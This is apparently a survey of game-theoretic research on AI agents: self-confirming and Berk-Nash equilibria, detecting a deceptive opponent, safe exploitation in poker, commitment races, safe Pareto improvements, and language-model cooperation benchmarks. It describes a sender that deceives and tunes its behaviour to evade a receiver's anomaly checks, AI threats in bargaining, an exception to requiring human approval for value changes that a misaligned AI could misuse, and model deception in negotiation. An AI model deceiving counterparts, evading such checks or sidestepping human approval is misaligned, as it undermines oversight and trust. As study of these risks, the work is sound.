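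Suppose A and B play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. A believes that B always defects. In fact, B defects in the first round and then copies A's previous move. A's best response to its belief is to defect every time, so B also defects every time. Both get 0 in every round, and A's predictions are never wrong.

If A cooperated in one round, it would lose 1, but B would cooperate in the next. A would then get 2 in every later round by continuing to cooperate, so the whole plan would be worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 17$.

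Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave this kind of trap its name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about the moves the players actually make, though not necessarily about what would happen otherwise. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the agents' strategies, $\hat{s}_B$ the strategy A thinks B is following, and $h$ the record of moves that two strategies produce. Then $s_A$ must be a best response to $\hat{s}_B$, and

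$$h(s_A, \hat{s}_B) = h(s_A, s_B).$$

The same must hold for B, which correctly believes that A always defects. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because A's strategy isn't a best response to B's actual strategy. But an onlooker couldn't tell that from their moves, since two agents that always defect make the same moves and are in a Nash equilibrium.

A has a reason to test its belief only if it has some doubt. Suppose it assigns probability $q$ to the copying rule and $1-q$ to constant defection. It can cooperate once, defect in the next round, and see what B does in that round. If B defects, A has lost 1 by testing. If B cooperates, A can return to cooperation, and its total from the start of the test is about 15.5. The test is worthwhile if $q$ is above 1/16.5, or about 6 per cent.

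If A knows B's payoffs, it sometimes doesn't need a test. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined the definition so that players use what they know about each other's payoffs to form beliefs about moves they haven't seen. Suppose A could offer B a trade worth 2 to each, but never does because it thinks B would refuse and A would lose 1. If A knows that B would get 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, it can work out that B would accept. Knowing B's payoffs doesn't help in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is a sensible strategy for B if it expects A to defect.

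Better feedback also helps agents notice a wrong model. Formenti (2026) proves in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that fewer combinations of actions can be self-confirming when players see more of what the others do. For example, if A could watch B play against an agent that cooperates, A would see B copy the cooperation.

### The least wrong model on the list

A test helps only if A's model can represent the pattern the test reveals. Suppose B sees A's move before choosing its own, and matches it in 90 per cent of rounds. Cooperating then earns A $3 \times 0.9 - 1 = 1.7$ on average, and defecting earns $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. But A assumes that B cooperates with some fixed probability $\theta$, whatever A does. Under that assumption defecting is always better by 1, so A defects, sees B cooperate in 10 per cent of rounds, and concludes that $\theta$ is 0.1. If A cooperates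 in a random tenth of its rounds as a test, B's overall rate of cooperation rises to 18 per cent. A raises its estimate of $\theta$ to 0.18 and still calculates that defecting is better.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where agents like this end up. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief includes only the possibilities on the player's list that come closest to the truth. These are the values of $\theta$ that minimise

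$$K(\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \ln\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is how often the player takes action $x$, $Q(y \mid x)$ is the true probability that it then observes $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability according to its model. $K$ is zero for a perfect fit. The formula also applies to the earlier agent that considers only 90 and 10 per cent cooperation when the truth is 60. $K$ is 0.31 for the 90 per cent hypothesis and 0.75 for the 10 per cent one, so the agent settles on 90 per cent.

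Because $\sigma$ appears in the formula, an agent's behaviour affects which false model fits best. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are unrelated, so a better one usually follows a bad one and a worse one usually follows a good one. The instructor's model leaves this out, so the instructor attributes the changes to praise or criticism. Since the instructor mostly criticises bad performances, criticism seems to help and praise seems to do harm.

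Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players with wrong models learn by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their behaviour may never settle, however. Nash and self-confirming equilibria are the special cases in which the true model is among those every player considers.

Another special case is the extreme form of cursed equilibrium, which the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. A cursed player knows how often others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. Suppose B has a data set that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good data are worth 10 to A and 6 to B, and bad data are worth nothing to either. The price is 4, so B offers the data only if they are bad. A acts as if B's chance of offering data of quality $t$ were

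$$(1-\chi)\,P(\text{offer} \mid t) + \chi\,P(\text{offer}),$$

where $\chi$ runs from 0 to 1. If $\chi$ is 0, A understands that an offer means bad data. If $\chi$ is 1, A learns nothing from the offer, thinks the data are worth 5 on average, and buys them. For values in between, A thinks they are worth $5\chi$, so it buys if $\chi$ is above 0.8. Every purchase loses it 4.

A could notice this mistake by recording whether its purchases turn out to be good or bad. If A is fully cursed, it expects half of them to be good, so under its model the chance of ten bad ones in a row is about one in a thousand.

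### Options an agent has not thought of

A may also be unaware of an action B can take. Suppose that in the stag hunt, B has a third option, to help catch the stag and then run off with all of it. This gives B 6 and A nothing if A hunts the stag, and gives B nothing if A hunts hares. If A knew about this option, it would hunt hares, because B does better by running off than by sharing. But A's payoff table has only two columns for B, and in that table hunting the stag together is an equilibrium. A hunts the stag and gets 0 instead of 3.

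Being unaware of an action is different from giving it a probability of zero. If A were certain that B wouldn't run off, it could still work out what it would lose if B did, and perhaps ask for a deposit. If A has never thought of the possibility, it can't do that.

A hypergame can represent this situation by giving each agent its own table, which describes the game as that agent sees it. B gains only if it also knows that A's table lacks a column. Otherwise B would expect A to see the danger and hunt hares, so B would hunt hares too.

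The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed games with unawareness, in which a player may reason about a smaller version of the game and discover more of it during play. For such games, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) adds to self-confirming equilibrium the condition that players' awareness stays constant during play. In the stag hunt, B's theft breaks this condition because A learns that theft is possible. Some games therefore have no self-confirming equilibrium, and *Self-confirming Games* (2017) gives an example. But if B had no reason to steal, A might never learn that theft is possible, and A's false picture of the game could last.

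### Testing the model against the record

Most errors are less obvious than a stolen stag and show up only as wrong frequencies. The agent that settled on 90 per cent cooperation could have found its mistake with simple arithmetic. If its model had been right, it would have seen about 90 cooperations in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3. It saw 60, ten standard deviations too few. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) makes the general point that an agent can come to believe the other agent is of a certain type even if it isn't.

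A model is harder to compare with the record if it predicts different probabilities in different rounds. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test for such models. A uses its model to generate, say, 50 sequences of moves B might have made in the situations that arose. It then scores each sequence, and B's real moves, by how well they fit the model's probabilities. If the real score would be very unusual among the generated ones, A rejects the model.

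In simulations with agents whose action probabilities changed at random from round to round, the test was nearly always right, even with 20 possible actions. It did badly when its only score was how often each action occurred overall, because all these agents took every action about equally often in the long run.

The results were weaker for agents that adapted to each other in 78 simple games. The test usually accepted correct models, but it missed many wrong ones because play never reached the situations where they were wrong. Accuracy improved a lot when the testing agent moved at random, though it stayed fairly low when the other agent was a neural network. A test like this can't help A if it always defects, because A's record then contains nothing unexpected.

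If A tests its model after every round, chance alone may eventually make a correct model look wrong. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a bet against the model. A starts with a stake of 1. After each round, it multiplies the stake by the probability of B's move under an alternative hypothesis, divided by the move's probability under the model. If the model is correct, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, however long A keeps testing.

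Suppose the model predicts 90 per cent cooperation and the alternative is 60 per cent. Each cooperation multiplies the stake by 2/3, and each defection multiplies it by 4. If the alternative is true, then by the paper's formula A will reject the model after at most about 14 rounds on average. If the true rate is 80 per cent and A tests for that, the average is at most about 83 rounds. A deviation half as large takes about four times as long to detect, and Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated football game on a grid. A doesn't need to know the right alternative in advance, because it can spread its stake over many alternatives.

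*Test-then-Punish* (2026) adds a statistical test to the grim trigger strategy, so that an agent punishes the other only when the test rejects the hypothesis that the other is following the agreed strategy. Suppose both agents defect by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. Ordinary grim trigger then ends cooperation after about ten rounds on average. If each agent instead uses a test with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever giving a false alarm, cooperation survives in at least 90 per cent of matches. But one agent can defect slightly more often than agreed for a long time before the other's test detects it.

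### Noticing a deeper reasoner

Detection is hardest when B knows A's model and chooses moves that fit it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit and offers a receiver part of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes the sender is either selfish or makes random offers. Refusing a low offer can push a selfish sender to offer more but has no effect on a random one, so the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it thinks is random.

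The real sender reasons more deeply than the receiver can model. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple selfish sender would almost never make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little, and the receiver keeps accepting.

Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. Suppose the sender offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times. The probability of this sequence under the random hypothesis is 1 in $11^{12}$, as it is for every other sequence. But the offers add up to only 1.6, while a random sender's would add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

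Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks based on this sort of evidence. The receiver compares its total reward with the totals from simulated games against each type of sender on its list. It also compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file compression program, and compares the result with simulated sequences, since a sequence with too many repeated offers compresses unusually well. If no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses all further offers, which it can do without understanding the sender's strategy.

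The sender knew how the checks worked, so it still pretended to be random but had to make more varied and more generous offers to avoid detection. In the best-documented setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. In a separate zero-sum game, a player that had been losing to a deeper reasoner used a similar check and switched to its safest strategy, after which both players got 0.

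A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver earned more. Against one deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Strict settings also made it refuse offers from truly random senders, although it would have gained by accepting. No setting was best against every sender, so choosing one only to maximise the receiver's own payoff would require some idea of which senders it is likely to meet. The deterrent works only if the sender knows about it, as it did in these simulations.

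### Acting without a trusted model

Once A has rejected its model, it still has to choose an action. Maximin, the rule that Littman's algorithm uses against a foe, picks the strategy with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the strategy whose largest possible regret (its shortfall from the best response, as before) is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{b}\Big[\max_{\pi'} u(\pi',b) - u(\pi,b)\Big]$$

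Here $\pi$ is A's strategy, $b$ is B's, and $u$ is A's payoff. The two rules can give opposite advice. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that B either always defects or plays grim trigger, and A has the same two options:

| A's strategy | B always defects | B plays grim trigger | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Grim trigger | −1 | 20 | −1 | 1 |

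Under maximin, A should defect, which avoids a possible loss of 1 but may give up 17. Under minimax regret, A should play grim trigger.

Minimax regret seems much more sensible here, but it depends on the list of strategies B might use. Suppose A adds a perverse strategy that cooperates in round one and then keeps cooperating only if A defected in that round. Against it, always defecting earns 30 and grim trigger earns only 1.1, so grim trigger has a regret of 28.9. Under minimax regret, A would then switch to constant defection because of a strategy that B would probably never use.

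A can also keep its model while allowing for some error in it. Formenti separates three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty about what will happen when the probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model on a list is correct, and misspecification is the possibility that none of them is. One rule from this literature values an action at

$$\min_{p}\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + c(p)\big\},$$

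where $p$ is a set of probabilities and $c(p)$ is a penalty that is larger for probabilities A finds less plausible. A then considers bad cases, but far-fetched ones count for less.

In the simplest version, the penalty is zero within some range and infinite outside it. Suppose A's model of the stag hunt gives B a 90 per cent chance of hunting the stag. If A also considers chances as low as 80 per cent, hunting the stag is worth at least $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, which is more than the 3 from hunting hares. If A considers chances as low as 70 per cent, the worst case for hunting the stag is 2.8, so A hunts hares. A can base the range on how far off its past forecasts have been.

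This sort of caution could make a self-confirming trap harder to leave, because it makes A less likely to try new actions. Formenti finds that greater aversion to uncertainty allows more self-confirming outcomes under two further assumptions, but not always.

### Exploiting a weakness within a limit

In a two-player zero-sum game, A can always fall back on an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. In matching pennies, A can toss its coin and break even on average. But suppose A thinks that B shows heads 70 per cent of the time. A would then expect to earn $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ per round by always showing heads.

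A can compromise by showing heads with probability $w$ and tossing the coin otherwise. If its model is right, A gains $0.4w$ per round. If B is a clever opponent that always shows tails in response, A loses $w$. With $w = 0.25$, A gains 0.1 in the first case and loses 0.25 in the second.

If A gives its model a probability of $c$ and expects the clever opponent otherwise, its average payoff is $w(0.4c - (1-c))$, which is positive if $c$ is above about 71 per cent. Since $w$ only scales the result, an agent that cares only about its average payoff should set $w$ to 0 or 1. A value in between makes sense for an agent that needs a firm limit on its losses.

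The usual standard for safe exploitation is stricter. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that the agent tries to profit from its opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game on average. It can do this by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's earlier mistakes. In large poker games, agents have to use approximate equilibrium strategies that can't guarantee the full value, so Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case payoff of the agent's own strategy as the guarantee instead.

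Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, allow a fixed loss instead. They tested their method mainly on Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, with a loss limit of 0.15 chips per hand. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each action and treats a habit as real only when the count clearly differs from equilibrium play. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows these habits with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. Finally, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the resulting strategy, and uses the strategy only if that amount is within the limit.

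Li and Huang compared this with simpler methods against 24 scripted opponents, with 800 hands per match:

| Method | Average gain per hand | Worst possible loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Best response, but only after small trials have made a profit | 0.034 | Not calculated |
| Best response to the model half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Modified game with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
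| Modified game with the loss limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing a best response half the time earned slightly more than the new method, but its worst possible loss was nearly 14 times the limit. A best response to an imperfect model can be extreme, and a perfect opponent could win at least 4 chips per hand from this one. Playing it half the time only halves that loss. The fixed version of the modified game did almost as well as the version with the limit, so most of the improvement came from hedging within each decision. But the fixed version had no way to limit its loss against other opponents.

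The limit also protected the agent from deliberate traps. One opponent played badly until the agent adapted, then switched to exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without the limit.

The agent's caution limited its earnings to about 18 per cent of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge. Lack of data was part of the reason. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent requires around 1,000 observations, and 800 hands provided only tens for each group of similar situations. Against 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, the agent found something to exploit in only one, rising to seven after 5,000 hands.

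The loss limit holds even if the agent's model of the opponent is badly wrong, but it depends on the rules of the game being complete. An opponent that can look at the agent's cards could break the limit, as B did in the stag hunt by using an option that A's table left out. Calculating a perfect opponent's best reply is also practical only in small games.

### What caution costs in mixed-motive games

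In a zero-sum game, A's worst result is B's best, so a skilled B has a strong reason to cause it. In a mixed-motive game, B may have to hurt itself to do so, and preparing for that can be a waste. Alon and colleagues advise against minimax play in such games because it stops an agent from benefiting from the interests the two share. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, maximin guarantees A only 0 per round, when it could be getting 2.

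Caution can also bring about the very defection it guards against, as it did with the wary agents in the stag hunt.

A can often get most of the protection while giving up much less if it limits its total loss instead of its worst payoff in each round. Suppose A is willing to lose 3 altogether. Each time it cooperates and B doesn't, it loses 1, so it can try three times. Against the B that copies, the first attempt is enough to start cooperation. It's usually better to make the attempts in a row than to spread them out, because some agents cooperate only after A has cooperated several times in a row. If B needs two in a row, two consecutive attempts are worth about 14.3 in the long run, while three isolated attempts lose 3.

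This works only if A's loss from a failed attempt would be small. If B could use a single act of cooperation to do permanent damage, for example by copying A's private keys, maximin is much easier to defend.

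## Bargaining and commitments under uncertainty about the other agent

An agent that is known to play safe is at a disadvantage in bargaining, because the other side can demand more from it. Suppose agents A and B have to divide a pie of 100. Each demands either 30 or 70 before it knows the other's demand. Each gets what it demanded if the demands fit within the pie, but if both demand 70, they get nothing:

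| | B demands 30 | B demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 70 |
| A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If A thinks B will demand 30 with probability $p$, A expects $70p$ from demanding 70 and 30 from demanding 30. A should demand 70 if $p$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If each agent thinks the other will demand 30 with probability 0.6, each expects 42 from demanding 70, so both demand 70 and get nothing.

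Demanding 70 was the best choice *ex ante*, given what each agent knew, but ruinous *ex post*, once the result was in. Even very capable agents can therefore make reasonable choices that lead to a costly war, which both will regret because a deal would have left them better off.

As in the message-format game, accurate forecasts don't remove the danger. In one equilibrium, each agent demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 otherwise, so both demand 70 about a third of the time.

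In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and programs that read each other's code can achieve cooperation. In the pie game, each agent's favourite outcome gives the other only 30, so even with better tools for making agreements, the agents must still settle which agreement to make.

### Private information

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations of why rational states might go to war. They may be unable to commit to a peace settlement, they may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies these explanations to AI systems.

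Clifton considers indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for conflict, because a lottery can divide almost anything. Suppose a territory is worth 100, a war would cost each side 20, and both agree that A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B. If they instead use a trusted simulator to award the territory at the same odds, A can expect 60 and B 40.

Private information makes bargaining harder. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, which the winner takes if they go to war. War costs each side 10, and B is either weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance. Only B knows which. War is therefore worth 20 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. A makes one offer, and they fight if B refuses. B always accepts an offer of 60, which leaves A with 40. An offer of 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak, but a strong B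 refuses it, and A then expects only 20 from the war. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 on average, so A makes it, and they fight whenever B is strong.

B can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. It could let in A's inspectors to prove its strength, and often the possibility of proof is enough, since A can treat a refusal as a sign of weakness. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case where this fails. The inspectors would also find a weak point in B's defences, which A could then attack, so a strong B would rather fight than let them in.

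In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each agent uses a program that reveals its private information only if the other agent's program has committed to use that information in an agreed way. In the example, the programs might give B 70 if it is strong and 25 if it is weak, and rule out any attack on the weak point. A then averages 52.5 instead of 50, and both types of B get more than they would from war. If A submits any other program, B reveals nothing and fights.

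DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each type of each agent expects at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to. The proof assumes a common prior, disclosures that nobody can fake, and commitments that depend on the other agent's commitments. They say that current systems can't make such disclosures and commitments. Even agents that could would still have to bargain over how to divide the payoffs, because many divisions satisfy the theorem's conditions.

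### Committing before knowing the other's commitment

In the pie game, both agents know all the payoffs, but neither knows what the other has decided to demand. Unlike military strength, a demand is something each agent chooses with the other in mind.

If A can bind itself to demand 70 and prove this before B commits, B does best by demanding 30. Both agents therefore want to commit first. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term from a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, and compares it to the game of chicken, where a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Transparency can prevent such commitments or encourage them. If A watches B closely, it may notice B preparing to commit in time to stop it, but B also has more reason to commit when A can see it do so.

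Races to commit first are most dangerous when commitments take time to verify. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Both may do so before either learns of the other's commitment.

B could avoid a clash by looking at A's program before choosing its own. But DiGiovanni points out in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) that this gives A a reason to demand more from agents that look, since they probably looked in order to adapt. In the pie game, B would get 30 for certain by looking and giving way, but given its estimate of 0.6, it expects 42 from committing without looking.

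Programs that read each other's code can fail in the same way. One such program demands 30 from any program that always demands 70, and demands 70 from all others. It exploits programs that give way and avoids a clash with those that never do. But if each agent expects the other to submit this program, each does best by submitting one that always demands 70, and both get nothing. This can happen even when each program can read the other perfectly, because the agents must choose their programs before any reading takes place. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses a similar pair of programs in an example about two AI assistants scheduling a meeting.

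### A model of bargaining without equilibrium

Most work on programs that read each other assumes that the agents submit their programs at the same moment. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) models a longer process with two phases. The phases are divided by a time $T$, when both agents first know which single program each has committed to.

After $T$, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if bargaining fails. They either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands, in which case each does what it said it would. The programs can be conditional. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

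Before $T$, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can make a commitment that the other agent can verify. This may be only partial, such as never accepting less than half, or handing later decisions to a successor with known goals.
- It can open or close an information channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking about strategies or developing new abilities.

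An agent may want to protect itself by closing the channel through which it sees the other agent's commitments. Suppose A plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. Meanwhile, B might commit to a high demand, hoping that A will see it and give way. If A closes its channel and B knows this, B has less to gain by committing early. But B can close its own channel for the same reason, and then each agent must choose without knowing what the other has done.

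The model keeps these simplifying assumptions:

- All commitments are fully credible.
- Neither agent has private information.
- Only two agents interact at a time, so neither considers its reputation with others.
- The developers' own choices, such as training an AI to be cooperative, are left out.

The agents don't have to commit at the same time or make all their commitments at once, and their abilities can change. They might not maximise expected utility, share a decision theory, or be able to verify each other's source code. DiGiovanni departs most importantly from standard theory by allowing the agents to have inaccurate beliefs about each other, so they might not play a Nash equilibrium.

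One objection is that capable agents would learn to predict each other, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. DiGiovanni replies that B's past choices depended on what it then believed about other agents. Those beliefs have probably changed, and the stakes may have been much lower then, so A can't easily tell from those choices what B will do now. The agents also have a reason not to learn too much, because an agent that knows the other's demand may have to accept the worse side of the deal. Another objection is that rational agents can predict each other by looking at their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks this would work only within clusters of agents that reason in very similar ways.

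This is a good case against assuming equilibrium, but it offers little evidence about how often agents would clash, which depends on their beliefs. If both agents in the pie game put $p$ at 0.4 instead of 0.6, both demand 30 and nobody loses everything. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable, and the model has no probabilities from which to estimate how common they would be.

### Choosing equilibria and priors in advance

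Developers might reduce the danger by coordinating before they deploy their agents, but they would need to agree on a specific equilibrium as well as on what counts as fair. Suppose A and B divide a new pie every day, and both developers want their agents to take turns demanding 70 while the other demands 30. If each developer trains its agent to take the first turn, both agents demand 70 on odd days and get nothing, then both demand 30 on even days and get 30 each. They average 15 a day instead of 50. This is an example of the equilibrium selection problem, because each agent is playing its part in a different fair equilibrium.

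Priors create a similar problem. If A thinks there is a 0.6 probability that B will demand 30, and B thinks there is a 0.4 probability that A will, then A demands 70, B demands 30, and they split the whole pie. If both start at 0.6, they get nothing. An estimate of 0.6 isn't unreasonable in itself, so a developer can't find the mistake by checking one agent alone. Priors about private information matter too. In the war example, A makes the generous offer and avoids war if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to be strong.

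Developers could settle such matters with a public coin toss or a shared prior. They would still be bargaining, since each would prefer the arrangement that favours its own agent. But they may find it easier to agree than their agents would, especially if they can talk before anyone has made a commitment.

### Fair demands and concessions

A simpler proposal is for each agent to demand a fair share and to reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose agents can now also demand 50. If B demands 70, A accepts with probability 0.7, and if A rejects, both get nothing. B then averages 49, slightly less than the 50 it would have got by demanding half, so if B knows A's policy, it has no reason to demand 70.

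However, B may have committed before it knew A's policy. If B thought that 60 per cent of agents give way and the rest follow A's policy, it expected demanding 70 to yield $0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 49 = 61.6$. A discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* makes the same point about agents that never give in to threats. B might not threaten an agent it knew to have this policy, but it may have expected a different one. Fair demands will probably be common, since more kinds of agents accept them, but they remove the risk only if nearly all agents make them.

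Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that agents with different ideas of fairness make graduated concessions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A thinks it deserves 70 while B thinks each deserves 50. A offers to take less than 70 if B takes slightly less than 30. B offers to take less than 50 if A takes slightly less than 50. They can settle on just under 50 for A and just under 30 for B. This wastes about 20, but A gains nothing from its more selfish idea of fairness, since it would have got 50 by agreeing with B.

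The difficulty is getting both agents to agree to the procedure. B may be confident that A would otherwise back down to avoid a fight. Once both have agreed, a fight is no longer a danger, so A can demand more. B may therefore refuse to join. A could promise to demand no more than it would have if B had stayed out, but it would then have to prove what that demand would have been.

Another idea is that agents don't need to rush into commitments, because an agent can later act as it would have wanted to commit to acting. This would save A from locking in a crude demand before it had thought of a better deal. But A still wouldn't know what B will demand. If both agents ignore each other's demands because knowing them would weaken their position, they face the original pie game again, each guessing what the other will do. Each also has to convince the other that it makes decisions this way.

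### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different kind of remedy, which makes clashes less costly instead of trying to prevent them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves neither worse off, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. If $U(p)$ lists both agents' payoffs under their original programs $p$, and $f(p)$ is the changed pair, then for both agents

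$$U(f(p)) \ge U(p) \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The simulated war is an example if the agents bargain exactly as before and use the simulator only when bargaining fails. Another example is a surrogate goal. A could build a successor that cares slightly more about a harmless new goal than about A's original one. An agent that wants to threaten the successor will then target the new goal, and carrying out the threat won't harm anything A originally cared about.

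DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. In the simplest version, A's program works as follows:

1. It checks whether B's program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out its part.
4. Otherwise, it plays its default against B's default.

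In the pie game, both programs might demand 70 by default, which would leave both agents with nothing, and both might propose 30 each as the improvement. But A might instead propose 70 for itself and 30 for B, while B proposes the reverse, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other.

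They prove that agents have an incentive to use programs that guarantee each of them at least

$$\min_{a \in E} u_i(a),$$

where $E$ is the set of efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other. In words, no agent does worse than in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the pie game, that is 30 for each.

Suppose agents A and B have both demanded 70 and are about to get nothing. A can add to its set every outcome that gives B exactly 30 and A at least 30. These outcomes are all better for A than nothing, and they give B no more than it could have got by conceding, so B has no new reason to bargain harder. B can likewise add every outcome that gives A exactly 30 and B at least 30. Both additions include the outcome where each agent gets 30.

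The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agents commit independently and at the same time.
- Each program can read the other's code, and each agent knows the other's payoffs.
- The possible outcomes vary continuously, as they do if the agents can use lotteries.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for both agents never makes the selection rule choose something worse for either.
- Each agent is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these fallback outcomes.
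- If two programs seem equally good to an agent, it chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.

This result is much stronger than one that assumes equilibrium, because the agents can otherwise be badly wrong about each other. But the guarantee can be weak. If A and B could divide the pie in any way, the efficient outcome each likes least would give it nothing, so the guarantee would be no better than a clash. The guarantee matters when fighting is worse than giving up everything. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the result, gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth 100 and would each lose 50 in a war. The guarantee raises each country's worst outcome from −50 to 0.

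The guarantee can also encourage larger demands. Suppose A thinks B is 40 per cent likely to demand 30 and will otherwise demand 70. Without the guarantee, A demands 30, since demanding 70 has an expected value of only 28. With it, each agent gets 30 if both demand 70, so the expected value of demanding 70 rises to $0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 30 = 46$, and A demands 70. If B also demands 70, B gets 30 instead of the 70 it would have got without the guarantee. The improvement is therefore safe only if the guarantee doesn't change what the agents demand.

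B could protect itself by refusing to renegotiate unless A's program makes the same demand of agents that don't renegotiate. But A might demand more from everyone because it expects most agents to renegotiate. B would then get 30 if it renegotiates and nothing if it doesn't. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers haven't settled whether B should also insist on protection against this.

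The center lists other gaps in the 2024 result. Its unpublished work suggests that simultaneous commitment may not be essential, but the center still needs to check this. It also says the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early commitments could rule them out. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if it could not reach any humans. An exception for such cases would need great care, since a misaligned AI could misuse it.

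### Cooperation mechanisms for language models

Many language models are already good at reaching deals. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students. It also finds differences between models in deception, arithmetic and following instructions that aren't visible in the final deals.

*CoopEval* tests which changes to the rules of a game help models cooperate. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The experimenters told each model to maximise its own points, and collected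 more than 50,000 decisions.

A score of 0 below means the payoff from everyone defecting, and 1 means the payoff from everyone cooperating. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common:

| Mechanism | How it works | Score with all models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with probability 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
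| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, who see each other's recent moves | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
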